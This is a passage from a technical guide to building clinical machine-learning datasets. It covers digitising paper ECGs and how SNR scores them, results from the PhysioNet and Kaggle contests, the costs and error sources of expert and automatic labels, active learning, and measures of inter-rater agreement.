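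An ECG recovered from paper can be checked without the original voltages, because lead II equals lead I plus lead III at every instant. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026) found that rules of this kind held almost exactly in three public collections, with a mismatch typically below a ten-thousandth of the signal's power. Standard printouts put the three leads in the same column, so a program can add leads I and III and compare the sum with lead II. This catches a misread lead but not a wrong scale, because the sum still holds if all three leads are half their true size. The check can also fail on printouts from old machines that recorded the leads at different times.

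Finding, flattening and scanning paper records usually takes much longer than extracting the signals by computer. The Akershus system takes 5.9 seconds per image with a graphics processor, so one computer could process 100,000 pages in a week. When Reyna and colleagues scanned mouldy printouts, the sheets often jammed, and the scanner destroyed two of them.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

To test a digitisation program, researchers need both the picture and the true voltages. They usually report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

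SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / error power)

Signal power is the sum of the squared true voltages, and error power is the sum of the squared differences between the true and recovered voltages. Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues printed this fraction upside down in *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images*, their account of a 2024 contest. That version would give the best programs the lowest scores, but the paper also states that higher is better, so they clearly meant the formula above.

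An SNR of 12.15 dB means that the error power is 6.1% of the signal power (10 to the power of −1.215). The typical error is the square root of that, about a quarter of the typical voltage. At 0.57 dB, the error power is 88% of the signal power. This is barely better than a flat line at zero volts, which would score 0 dB.

Before scoring a recovered trace, evaluators slide it to where it best fits the original, since a small shift of the whole trace makes no difference to a doctor. The 2024 contest allowed shifts of up to 0.5 seconds, the Akershus team allowed up to 0.1 seconds, and a later contest on the website Kaggle allowed up to 0.2 seconds, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

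Sliding the whole trace can't correct for a curled page, because the shift varies across the page. If a wave of frequency *f* has the right shape but is shifted by a time *t*, the error power is 4 sin²(π*ft*) times the signal power. One pixel at 200 dots per inch is about 5 milliseconds, so for a wave that repeats 10 times a second, an error of one pixel limits the score to 10 dB, even if the shape is perfect. Stenhede and colleagues looked at their low-scoring traces and mostly found this kind of misalignment, not wrongly shaped waves.

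### The 2024 contest and its stained printouts

PhysioNet runs an annual contest, the George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge. In 2024 the organisers asked for programs that could digitise ECG images, diagnose from them, or both, and 62 teams took part. The organisers supplied ECG-Image-Kit, a free program that draws realistic printouts from digital ECGs and adds wrinkles, shadows and handwriting. Teams could use it to make as many training images as they wanted, all with known voltages.

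The organisers made the hidden test images from real paper. They used ECG-Image-Kit to draw 1,977 ECGs, 977 from PTB-XL and 1,000 from Emory University's hospitals in the US, then printed, scanned and photographed them. Next they soaked pages in water, stained them with coffee and soy sauce, and sealed them damp in envelopes. They left the envelopes somewhere humid for six weeks, until many pages grew mould, then scanned and photographed the pages again. The resulting collection, ECG-Image-Database, has 35,595 images but only 1,977 independent ECGs, because each ECG appears in about 18 versions.

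The winning digitisation team, SignalSavants, scored 12.15 dB on the leaderboard and 0.57 dB on an extended set. According to PhysioNet's *Results for the 2024 Challenge*, the leaderboard used only colour and black-and-white scans of PTB-XL printouts, while the extended set added phone photos, damaged pages and photos of computer screens. The second-placed team scored 5.49 dB on the leaderboard but 1.47 dB on the extended set, beating the winner on the test that more closely resembles a neglected archive.

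Neither ranking included the Emory ECGs, so they provide little evidence about performance at a second hospital. Reyna and colleagues also tested a commercial program, PMcardio, which did better than every contest entry, but its results also varied with the type of image.

### Norwegian scans and American printouts

Stenhede and colleagues tested their later system on pages from their own hospital, which still had the digital originals for comparison. They printed 266 patients' ECGs on two sheets each, then scanned every sheet and photographed it with two phones, which gave 1,596 images. The average SNR was 19.65 dB for the scans, which corresponds to an error power of 1.1% of the signal power. For photos, it was 12.19 dB with one phone and 10.47 dB with the other.

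They then ran the system on all 35,595 images from the 2024 contest. It scored 7.34 dB on clean colour scans, between 1.05 and 2.03 dB on phone photos, and about 1.8 dB on scans of deteriorated pages.

The scores for clean scans from the two sources differ by 12.3 dB, which is a 17-fold difference in error power. Stenhede and colleagues think paper speed is a likely cause, since the contest pages were recorded at 25 mm per second and the Norwegian ones at 50. Speed probably explains only part of the gap, because doubling it halves the timing error caused by a one-pixel mistake, which cuts the error power to about a quarter, a gain of 6 dB. The other 6 dB must have other causes, perhaps differences in printing, scanning or page layout. A hospital therefore can't assume that a program will do as well on its own pages as on another source's.

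The Norwegian system's 7.34 dB is not directly comparable with the contest winner's 12.15 dB, because the winner was scored on PTB-XL pages alone, while Stenhede and colleagues' test included Emory pages and used a different alignment rule. On the same clean colour scans as their own system, they list the contest winner at 4.93 dB.

### The Kaggle contest and later work

In October 2025 PhysioNet (2025) announced a new contest with Kaggle, offering $50,000 in prizes, and called signal extraction "a largely unsolved problem". Scores were much higher this time. *Paper to Pulse*, one contestant's account, gives a final score of 19.74 dB, which ranked 24th among 1,425 entries. The best provisional score was already 20.69 dB with 43 days to go, according to CLIST's *PhysioNet*, a copy of the rankings at that point. Kaggle calculates provisional and final scores on different parts of the hidden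 data.

Sources disagree about whether the contest images are real. McIntosh, Lashgari and colleagues, in *End-to-End ECG Digitisation with Soft Segmentation and BiLSTM Signal Reconstruction*, call them synthetic and say that their program still needs testing on real scans. The organisers describe the new training data as images of physical printouts. The training set has 977 ECGs from PTB-XL, each in nine versions, which Qasmi and Ali list as a clean original, two ordinary scans, a phone photo, a screen photo, a stained page, a damaged page and two scans of a mouldy page. The organisers are more likely to be right, because these details match the pages they had stained and left to grow mould.

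The images show real patients' heartbeats on pages that software drew and people then printed, damaged and photographed. They therefore test a program on real stains and camera angles, but not on decades-old heat-sensitive paper or the page designs of many different manufacturers.

The training data probably also explain much of the improvement since 2024. In the first contest, most teams trained on simulated damage and encountered real damage only in the test. Kaggle contestants could train on real photos and stained pages made in the same way as the test images. Qasmi and Ali cite an earlier program that scored 7.93 dB on synthetic images and 0.70 dB on real scans, which shows how much a mismatch between training and test images can lower the score.

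McIntosh and colleagues trained a program on the Kaggle data and kept 147 ECGs, with nine images each, for testing. They put all versions of an ECG in the same part of the split, so no test ECG appeared in the training data. The program scored 16.89 dB on average, with a standard deviation of 3.11 dB, and most types of damage made little difference. Overlapping traces and heavily obscured stretches caused most of the remaining errors.

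Qasmi and Ali report an even higher figure for the same 977 ECGs, 25.56 dB, with almost no difference between clean images (25.70 dB) and photos of screens (25.24 dB). Caution is warranted because they assembled their program from parts that Kaggle contestants had already trained, probably on some of the same pages. They also give separate scores for only five of the nine image types.

Their averaging method can also hide failures, because they average the ratios of signal to error power before converting to decibels. If one image scores 30 dB (a ratio of 1,000) and another scores 0 dB (a ratio of 1), the average ratio is about 500, or 27 dB. Averaging the decibel values instead gives 15 dB, which better reflects that the second image was useless.

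Their comparison with older methods is more informative because the differences are large. A program with fixed rules scored −4.83 dB overall and had more error than signal on every type of image. Straightening the page first with a neural network raised its score on phone photos from −6.25 to −2.84 dB but lowered it on clean images from −1.95 to −3.61 dB. Clean images are already flat, so small mistakes in locating the grid only add distortion.

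The main results so far come from quite different tests:

| Program | Test images | Average SNR | Equivalent error power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 contest winner | PTB-XL printouts, scans only | 12.15 dB | 6% |
| 2024 contest winner | PTB-XL printouts, all types of image | 0.57 dB | 88% |
| Stenhede and colleagues | Akershus printouts, scans | 19.65 dB | 1% |
| Stenhede and colleagues | Akershus printouts, phone photos | 10.47–12.19 dB | 6–9% |
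| Stenhede and colleagues | 2024 contest pages, clean colour scans | 7.34 dB | 18% |
| Stenhede and colleagues | 2024 contest pages, phone photos | 1.05–2.03 dB | 63–79% |
| *Paper to Pulse* | Kaggle's hidden test set | 19.74 dB | 1% |
| McIntosh and colleagues | Kaggle training pages kept for testing | 16.89 dB | 2% |

A hospital that plans to digitise an archive can run its own test, as Akershus did, if it still has the digital originals of some printed ECGs. Most of these ECGs will be recent, so the test should include deliberately creased or faded copies, with a separate score for each type of page.

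Mixing digitised and original recordings in one training set creates a further risk. If most examples of a rare disease come from an old paper archive and most healthy examples come from a modern digital one, a model could separate the two groups by the marks that digitisation leaves, such as missing fine detail, without learning anything about the disease. To prevent this, developers can print and digitise the healthy recordings too, so that both groups have the same flaws.

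### Diagnosing from the image

A model can also diagnose directly from the picture, without recovering voltages. In the 2024 contest, teams had to recognise 11 categories, such as atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack. Some of the reference labels came from ECG software. The winner used an image model, according to Computing in Cardiology's *The George B. Moody PhysioNet/CinC Challenge*. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.82 on the scans and 0.73 on the extended set. The winning digitisation program's score dropped much more sharply, from 12.15 to 0.57 dB.

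Some teams diagnosed well despite digitising badly. Chou and González (2024), in *Dual Deep Learning System to Digitize and Classify 12-lead ECGs*, scored about 0.4 dB for digitisation but came second in diagnosis, with a macro-F1 of 0.74. Their diagnostic model used the image instead of the recovered signals, so this result doesn't show that a model can diagnose well from badly recovered signals.

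A recovered signal with a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) may still allow a good diagnosis. A slow drift of the baseline or a slight stretch of the time axis can greatly lower the SNR while leaving every wave recognisable. Reyna and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault, because errors in the tallest waves dominate it even when they don't affect the diagnosis.

A high SNR can also be misleading. Consider a simplified heartbeat with an early wave, called the P wave, 0.1 mV high and 0.1 seconds wide, a main spike of 1 mV lasting 0.1 seconds, and a later wave of 0.3 mV lasting 0.16 seconds. The P wave shows that the upper chambers of the heart are contracting normally, and its absence is a main sign of atrial fibrillation, but it contributes only about 1% of the signal power. A program that erased every P wave but copied the rest perfectly would score about 19 dB, matching the best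 systems, yet it could make a healthy rhythm look like fibrillation.

Comparing medical measurements is therefore a useful addition to SNR. *Paper to Pulse* did this for 200 ECGs from another collection, using images drawn by ECG-Image-Kit. It ran the same measuring software on the original and recovered versions of lead II. The heart rate differed by 0.2 beats a minute on average, the width of the main spike by 7 milliseconds and the QT interval, which some drugs lengthen dangerously, by 10 milliseconds. These errors are small, but the images were computer-generated and had never been printed or photographed.

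Whether to digitise first or diagnose from the image depends partly on how many labels are available. Xie and colleagues pretrained an image model, then adapted it with 1% or 10% of the labelled examples in two collections. They compared it with ECG-FM, a model pretrained on waveforms, which received the digital signals:

| Task | Labels used | Image model, AUROC | ECG-FM on waveforms, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
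| Predicting sex | 1% | 0.759 | 0.681 |
| Predicting sex | 10% | 0.788 | 0.866 |
| Structural heart disease | 1% | 0.686 | 0.657 |
| Structural heart disease | 10% | 0.730 | 0.795 |

With few labels, the image model did better than the waveform model, ECG-FM, although for heart disease the difference was well within the variation between ECG-FM's runs. With ten times as many labels, ECG-FM was clearly ahead. However, a hospital with only paper records would have to digitise them before using ECG-FM, and the comparison does not account for the errors this would introduce.

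The image model's main strength was how well it handled damaged images. With 1% of the labels, its AUROC for predicting sex fell only from 0.766 on clean images to 0.742 on the most heavily damaged ones. The AUROC of a standard method trained on the same collection fell from 0.756 to 0.639.

Xie and colleagues also tested the model on 312 scanned printouts from a hospital in Nanjing, which one cardiologist had labelled. It detected some conditions well, including thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber (AUROC 0.952) and a complete block in the right branch of the heart's electrical conduction system (0.928). For first-degree block, a delay in the electrical signal between the upper and lower chambers, its AUROC was 0.581, little better than guessing.

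Image size is a likely reason for the model's poor results on first-degree block. The model shrinks each page to 224 by 224 pixels, so 10 seconds of signal occupy at most 224 columns and each pixel covers at least 45 milliseconds. Doctors diagnose first-degree block when the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds, and a delay of 240 milliseconds exceeds that threshold by less than one pixel. More training cannot recover a difference that shrinking has removed from the image. The rival models also did badly on this diagnosis. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had few examples of each condition.

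Image models can also learn from the wrong part of the page. Many machines print an automatic diagnosis above the trace, and doctors write their own comments beside it. A model trained on whole pages could learn to read the words "atrial fibrillation" instead of recognising the rhythm in the trace, then fail on pages without the text. Developers should cover everything except the trace and grid before training, which also removes the patient's name.

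### Fetal heart-rate traces

Labour wards use cardiotocographs, which plot a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions on a strip of paper. In many countries the strip moves at only 1 cm a minute and shows 20 beats per minute as 1 cm. At 200 dots per inch, a pixel then covers 0.76 seconds and a quarter of a beat per minute. Doctors look for temporary rises of 15 beats per minute lasting 15 seconds as a sign of health. Such a rise is 59 pixels high and 20 wide, so scanning preserves it, but changes from one beat to the next are lost because a fetal heart beats more than twice a second. American wards usually run the paper at 3 cm a minute, so a program also needs the paper speed. SNR can be misleading for these recordings because the heart rate stays far above zero. A program that is always wrong by 5 beats per minute on a rate of 140 scores 29 dB, even though that error can be as large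 as the variations doctors want to see. Evaluators should subtract the average rate from the true trace before calculating the signal power.

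## Producing the labels

A digital or recovered trace still needs a label before it can train or test a model. The hospital has usually recorded a diagnosis already, but that record leaves out much of what a model needs. Developers can pay experts to mark the recordings, derive weak labels from existing records, or combine the two.

### What routine care leaves out

A neurologist who reads a night of EEG might report "two seizures from the left temporal lobe". That is enough for the treating doctor to adjust a drug. But a seizure detector usually learns from short segments, and a 12-hour recording contains 4,320 segments of ten seconds. If each seizure lasted 90 seconds, about 18 of these segments show one. The report doesn't identify which ones, and labelling every segment "seizure" would mislabel more than 99% of them.

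Clinical notes also omit events that needed no action. In *Standard practices in cardiac monitoring*, intensive-care nurses said they recorded heart rhythms only when something significant happened or someone intervened, partly because they were short of time and staff. One nurse did not record changes that resolved by themselves. A monitoring model should detect such brief arrhythmias, but the chart does not distinguish them from normal rhythm.

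Filling these gaps by hand is slow. *Feasibility of a German High-Frequency Neonatal and Pediatric Intensive Care Dataset* (Olivier, Lauterbach Oprea and colleagues, 2026) describes AIx-Neo-Guard, a dataset from a nine-bed unit in Aachen. It covers 400 admissions and about 3,600 patient days, and staff have added more than 20,000 annotations. About a fifth of these mark breaths in which a patient actively breathed out against the ventilator. Others mark nursing care, X-rays and pauses in breathing.

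Staff found some events by studying the waveforms in software built for the project. They copied others from the hospital's computer system and took body positions from paper notes. Another 117 admissions are missing because of technical faults or because nobody linked the patient's identity to the recordings. Short stays were especially likely to be missing, since a patient could go home before a clinician had time to make the link.

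Even 20,000 annotations cover little of the signal. A newborn takes roughly 50 breaths a minute, so labelling every breath in seven hours of recording would take more than 20,000 annotations. One of the project's studies used 6,304 annotations from only 18 newborns. Olivier and colleagues list the manual annotations as only partly available, so a developer can't assume that an unmarked stretch is normal.

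### Comparing the sources

Labels differ in how much new expert work they need and in the mistakes they tend to contain:

| Source | New expert work | Detail | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert marking the signal | Minutes per recording, or far more for every beat | Down to single beats | Oversights and personal thresholds |
| Panel with adjudication | Two or three times as much | Down to single beats | Mistakes that the readers share |
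| Text reports | One-off work to turn phrases into labels | Usually the whole recording | Omitted findings, vague wording, wrong translations into labels |
| Machine statements | None | Usually the whole recording | The same mistake on every similar trace |
| Billing codes | None | A visit or hospital stay | Codes chosen for payment, changes in coding practice |
| Bedside charts | None | An hour or an event | Rounded times and uncharted events |

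ECG software can be fairly accurate for one diagnosis and poor for a related one. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* checked ECGs from Swedish primary care in which the software had reported one of these two rhythms. The software was right in 846 of 908 reports of fibrillation (93%), but in only 53 of 80 reports of flutter (66%). The study did not check ECGs in which the software reported neither rhythm, so it doesn't show how many cases the software missed.

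Billing codes describe the recording even less directly. A code for atrial fibrillation applies to a whole hospital stay, during which several of the patient's ECGs may have shown a normal rhythm. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* warns that hospitals choose codes partly to maximise payment, and that patients with the same illness can receive different codes. A change in billing practice could therefore look like a change in disease. Codes are more useful for finding recordings that an expert should read than for labelling them.

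Bedside charts can record times more precisely, but not precisely enough to label a ten-second ECG segment. At the Amsterdam hospital that Galanty and colleagues studied, nurses chart one of 16 rhythms about once an hour. The researchers paired each entry with an ECG segment within a minute of the charted time, but nurses often round that time to the hour. If a nurse sees fibrillation at 14:40 and records the time as 15:00, the paired segment may show a heart that has already returned to normal. Experts confirmed 91% of the fibrillation labels they checked and 77% of those for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. Labels with such errors can still help in training.

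### The cost of expert reading

The status epilepticus example needed about 10,500 EEGs. Koren, Herta and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, timed four specialists as they read EEGs from critically ill patients. They took 3.3 minutes on average for each six-hour recording. If three experts read every recording at that speed, the total is:

10,500 recordings × 3 readers × 3.3 minutes = 103,950 minutes, or roughly 1,730 hours

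The labeling is about a year of full-time work for one specialist. The four readers' averages ranged from 2.5 to 4.0 minutes, so the total could be from 1,310 to 2,100 hours.

Marking a recording in full takes longer. Software had already picked out suspicious patterns for these readers, who had to finish each recording within five minutes, or seven at most. They answered questions about each six-hour recording as a whole and did not mark where each seizure started and stopped. Koren and colleagues cite a study in which conventional reading took 38 minutes per 24 hours of EEG. At that rate, a six-hour recording takes 9.5 minutes and the total rises to about 5,000 hours.

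Quick reading also produced errors. Compared with a slower consensus reading, the four specialists had an average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 82% for seizure patterns. If a reader with these averages labeled all 10,500 recordings, of which 139 are positive, they would correctly identify 121 positives but also mislabel about 1,840 negatives as positive. The real number of false positives would probably be lower, because Koren and colleagues' recordings contained many abnormal patterns that are easy to mistake for seizures. Still, a single quick reading is a poor reference standard for a rare condition.

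Not every recording needs three readings. For the slower consensus, two specialists read each recording and a third joined them only when they disagreed, which happened in about 30% of cases. At 3.3 minutes a reading, labeling the 10,500 recordings this way would take about 1,330 hours, instead of 1,730 for three readings of each.

Recruiting the experts can be as hard as paying them. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets*, asked intensive-care staff in Bristol to mark when patients were being gradually taken off a ventilator. The first email brought six signed consent forms and no annotations. The researchers then ran workshops that counted towards trainees' professional development, and recruited a member of the clinical staff to encourage colleagues. After 28 days, 12 people had annotated 31 different admissions.

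Wac and colleagues then asked clinicians to write rules (labelling functions) instead, such as a combination of ventilator settings that indicates weaning. Nine people wrote 65 sets of rules, and the software took an average of 80 seconds to apply one set to nearly two million hours of data. But the labels were less consistent than those made by hand, as two people's rules disagreed on 34% of hours on average, compared with 16% for hand labels. Rules are most useful when the recorded measurements clearly define the event. Several people's rules can be combined by majority vote.

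### Turning reports into labels

Because doctors' reports repeat the same phrases, expert work on them can be reused. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, collected 10,075 different diagnostic statements: 4,200 from the Montreal Heart Institute, 3,811 from MIMIC-IV and 2,064 from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Two cardiologists independently matched the statements to a list of 77 diagnoses, and a third settled their disagreements. A program could then look up the statements in each report and attach the matching diagnoses to the ECG.

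The Montreal collection alone has 1.45 million ECGs. At one minute per item, a cardiologist would need about 24,000 hours to read them all, but only 168 hours to review the 10,075 statements. However, one wrong match affects every ECG whose report contains that statement, so it makes sense to check the most common statements most carefully. Statements for rare diagnoses need the same care, because a single wrong match could spoil most of the examples.

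The mapping can't restore a finding that the original doctor left out. It also can't add detail to a short list of diagnoses. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues had labels for only six diagnoses on 345,779 Brazilian ECGs, so they treated those ECGs as unlabelled.

Reports from other hospitals contained new wording, some of it in French, so the team trained BERT, a language model, on 640,518 labelled paragraphs, many of them produced by translating and recombining existing ones. BERT then labelled the reports from seven outside hospitals, and the team used these labels as the reference standard for external validation. The diagnostic models' average AUROC at those hospitals was 0.983, but this measures agreement with BERT's labels.

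### PTB-XL and the machine-labelled Emory ECGs

PTB-XL combines human and automatic labelling. According to Wagner and colleagues, up to two cardiologists labelled each ECG. Galanty and colleagues describe the process as automatic interpretation followed by a cardiologist's review. The diagnostic statements fall into five broad classes, including conduction disturbance and heart attack. Many ECGs belong to more than one class, so the class totals add up to 27,765, although the collection has 21,799 ECGs. A test that accepts only one answer per ECG would therefore count some correct answers as errors.

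Reviewing an automatic reading is faster than starting from scratch, but a wrong reading can mislead the reviewer. *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* tested 196 doctors. When the automatic reading was wrong, the odds that a doctor misclassified the ECG were 32 times as high. Part of this increase is probably due to the traces themselves, since those that confuse software are often hard for people too. Even so, the result is a good reason to hide automatic readings from anyone making a reference standard.

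*PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) later added measurements and machine-generated diagnostic statements for the same ECGs. The measurements and statements come from two commercial programs, the University of Glasgow's and GE Healthcare's 12SL, and an open-source tool supplies further measurements. Developers can use the statements to find ECGs on which the software and the cardiologists disagree, and send those for another reading. They need to keep the software's statements separate from the cardiologists' labels, because a PTB-XL result based on 12SL statements is not comparable with one based on the cardiologists' labels.

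For the 2024 PhysioNet contest, Reyna and colleagues took the labels for the 1,000 Emory ECGs from 12SL, GE's ECG analysis software. Several generations of GE machines had recorded the ECGs between 2010 and 2022, and the stored readings also came from GE's software. The researchers reran every ECG through the latest version of 12SL so that one set of rules applied throughout. This made the labels consistent but added no cardiologist's opinion, so a model's diagnostic score on the Emory ECGs measures how well it agrees with 12SL. The published commands for preparing the PTB-XL files also load 12SL statements, so anyone who reuses those files should check which labels they contain.

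For a diagnostic test, cardiologists could read a random sample and report how often 12SL was wrong for each diagnosis, which would be a cheaper improvement than relabelling everything.

### Choosing which recordings to label

Active learning reduces the work by using a partly trained model to choose what experts should label next. The commonest version, uncertainty sampling, selects the recordings on which the model's probabilities are least decisive. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

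*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's probability that the recording is positive. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when *p* is 0.9 and to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99. Labeling a recording with a *p* of 0.5 is likely to improve the model more than labeling one with a *p* of 0.99, because the second label would usually confirm the model's prediction.

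Xu, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating neurophysiologic data at scale with optimized human input*, tested several ways of choosing recordings, including this one. They used clips of about 90 seconds from electrodes implanted in the brains of people with epilepsy. The procedure was:

1. Pretrain a network on unlabelled clips, so that it learns common patterns.
2. Choose 1% of the training data at random and label it.
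3. Train the last layers of the network on these labels.
4. Apply the network to the unlabelled data and rank the data by uncertainty or another measure of usefulness.
5. Label the top-ranked 2%, add it to the training set and train again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until accuracy stops improving.

On average, the method needed about a sixth as many labels as standard training to reach similar accuracy, though some of that saving came from pretraining rather than the choice of clips. Xu and colleagues ran the experiment on data that experts had already labelled, so they didn't time experts labelling the selected clips. Their reported 83% saving in time assumes that ambiguous clips take no longer to label than others, but they may well do.

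Uncertainty sampling can miss cases that the model confidently gets wrong. If a model gives an unusual kind of seizure a probability of 0.01, the clip ranks near the bottom and no expert sees it. Some methods therefore select for variety as well as uncertainty, and a simple precaution is to choose part of every batch at random. Random choice can even be better overall. *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (2026) cites an EEG study in which randomly chosen samples were more representative and produced a more accurate model than the alternative, but it also cites an ECG study in which choosing uncertain samples beat random choice on all three tasks.

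Developers can also make each label quicker to produce. For example, software might propose the start and end of an event for an expert to correct. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), an ecology review, distinguishes faster labelling from choosing which samples to label. Developers can combine the two approaches, but proposed labels carry the same risk as automatic ECG readings, so they are safer to use in training data than in a test set.

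### A paediatric archive of 1.6 million hours

Active learning is most attractive when the archive is huge and the event is rare. *Accelerating Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes a project with more than 1.6 million hours of unlabelled ECG from over 9,000 children in intensive care. The researchers wanted to detect junctional arrhythmias, which start near the junction between the heart's upper and lower chambers and can be dangerous after heart surgery.

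The researchers began with diagnostic ECGs that the hospital had stored separately and events that staff had noticed on the ward. This produced 154.9 hours of labelled signal, but the labelling took a lot of clinicians' time and the examples came from too narrow a range of patients. The labels were still good enough to train a first classifier.

The team then combined uncertainty sampling with a search for similar segments. Like Scagnetto's re-identification program, the search compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the waveforms. The search retrieved the segments closest to known junctional arrhythmias for experts to check, and 60.2% of the retrieved segments showed the arrhythmia. If it were present in 1% of the archive, for instance, experts would have to read about 6,000 random segments to find as many cases as in 100 retrieved ones.

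With this approach, the project assembled 189.2 hours of expert-labelled ECG from 1,447 children. This is about one hour in every 8,500 in the archive, but it includes far more junctional arrhythmias than a random selection would.

### Why the test set needs its own selection

A test set chosen by active learning gives misleading results. Suppose a model gives confident scores to 9,000 recordings and is right on 97% of them, and gives uncertain scores to another 1,000 and is right on 60%. Its overall accuracy is 93.3%, but its measured accuracy on a test set of only uncertain recordings would be about 60%. Another model with different weaknesses could score much higher on that test set, even if it were less accurate overall.

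Like searching hospital reports, searching for similar segments can make sensitivity look too high because it tends to miss unusual forms of the disease.

Weighting can correct an uneven selection only if every recording had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. Strict uncertainty sampling fails this condition because it never selects recordings with confident scores. Developers should therefore draw the test patients at random before active learning starts. If they enrich the test set with likely positives, they should note each recording's chance of selection and include some recordings from every group. Xu and colleagues set aside four patients for testing before they began, which kept the test separate, but four people are too few to represent the range of epilepsy.

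### AI models as labellers

General-purpose language models can read reports without a hand-made dictionary of phrases. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*, published in January 2026, tested a version of GPT-4 on reports that the Glasgow program wrote for patients with chest pain. After receiving 300 examples, the model sorted the reports into clinical categories with 85.9% accuracy. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

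Even a language model that interprets reports perfectly will reproduce their errors. Suppose a machine statement is right 93% of the time, as in the Swedish study of atrial fibrillation, and a language model interprets it correctly 86% of the time. If the errors are independent and don't cancel out, only about 80% of the labels will be right. A better language model could raise this to at most 93%.

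A fair test also needs to account for human error. For *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction*, two experts labelled 2,000 heart reports and agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers then scored each expert's own labels against the agreed ones, to compare with the language model's score. If experts working alone often differ from the consensus on an item, the model's errors on that item may reflect unclear reports.

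Rules against sending patient data to online services often make a local model the practical choice. In *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, Fang, Holgate and colleagues (2025) tested open models from the Llama and Mistral families on 280 annotated letters from King's College Hospital in London. A hospital can run these models on its own computers. Each new hospital needs its own annotated sample, because its doctors may use different abbreviations and leave different things unsaid.

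Labelling directly from the waveform is harder to evaluate. *ECG-LLM* (2026) describes a model that takes in a raw ECG and writes a short diagnosis. The model learned from existing reports, used as weak labels, and a second language model judged its answers against reference reports. A high score would show only that its answers match the reports, which may themselves be wrong.

*Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) notes that many studies score a generated report by counting the words it shares with the original. This can be badly misleading, since "atrial fibrillation" and "no atrial fibrillation" differ by one word. For now, it is sensible to use language models to suggest training labels and flag doubtful ones, but experts still need to label the test set by looking at the signal.

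### What to settle before labelling starts

A labelling protocol must first define each label and the stretch of signal it covers. Several of Wac and colleagues' clinicians questioned what they were supposed to mark, and said that a precise definition was essential. The labelled stretch should also match the model's input. Galanty and colleagues' experts labelled ten-second segments, but the model saw only the first five seconds. If the rhythm changed in the last five seconds, the model could classify its input correctly and still be marked wrong.

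People labelling recordings need more options than "present" and "absent". *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* let doctors abstain when they could not identify the rhythm, and recorded their reasons. All but two of the abstentions were due to noise or an unclear waveform. The protocol should also define "uncertain", because people may use it differently. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, one cardiologist chose "cannot exclude AF" for 119 of 1,843 ECGs, and another for 63. The protocol should state how uncertain answers count in the final test, because dropping them leaves an easier set of recordings. It should also keep "not assessed" separate from "absent".

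All readers should see the same leads, scale and filtering, but not the automatic reading or a colleague's answer. Whether they should also see the patient's history depends on the model's purpose. Koren and colleagues gave their readers a short history but withheld the original EEG reports and the diagnosis. If a model will receive only the signal, labels that depend on the history may train it to recognise something that the signal doesn't contain.

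In the smartwatch study, doctors who often saw such ECGs had less than half the odds of error of other doctors, while years of clinical experience made no clear difference. A short qualifying test on similar recordings may therefore be a better way to choose readers than seniority.

The team should also set rules for settling disagreements from the start. Galanty and colleagues divided 600 segments into six batches and gave each batch to a different pair of doctors. A senior clinician made the final decision when the pair disagreed about the rhythm or about whether the segment was too noisy to label, or when both were unsure. This arrangement misses mistakes that both doctors make, so it is worth sending the senior clinician some agreed cases as well. The team should store each doctor's original answer alongside the final label, since it will need the original answers to calculate inter-rater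 agreement.

A pilot will usually expose gaps in the instructions. The two experts who labelled the 2,000 heart reports worked through all of them twice and refined their guidelines after each round. Readers have to apply changes like these to recordings they have already labelled, or the same trace could receive different labels at different times. For the test set, the definitions should be final before anyone sees the model's answers, because a later change could make wrong answers count as correct.

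## Checking how far the labels can be trusted

When experts independently label the same recordings, they disagree on some of them. Researchers can't measure a model's accuracy precisely against disputed labels, so they report how often the experts agreed. The usual measures of agreement can be misleading when a condition is rare. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two experts can make the same mistake.

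### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of recordings to which two readers give the same label. Suppose two neurologists look for a rare kind of seizure in 1,000 EEGs, and each reports it in 20:

| | Reader B: seizure | Reader B: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: seizure** | 5 | 15 |
| **Reader A: none** | 15 | 965 |

The two readers agree on 970 EEGs, or 97%, but neither reader flagged 965 of those. At least one reader flagged 35 EEGs, and both flagged only five of those.

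Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Here *a* is the observed agreement, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of recordings that each reader labels positive. The chance agreement, *e*, is the agreement two readers would reach if they kept these shares but labelled independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, *e* is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.961, and kappa is 0.23. If each reader had reported seizures in half of the EEGs and the observed agreement were still 97%, kappa would be 0.94.

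Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1 avoids it by using a different correction:

AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), with *g* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In this formula *p* is the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂. For the two neurologists, *g* is 0.039 and AC1 is 0.97.

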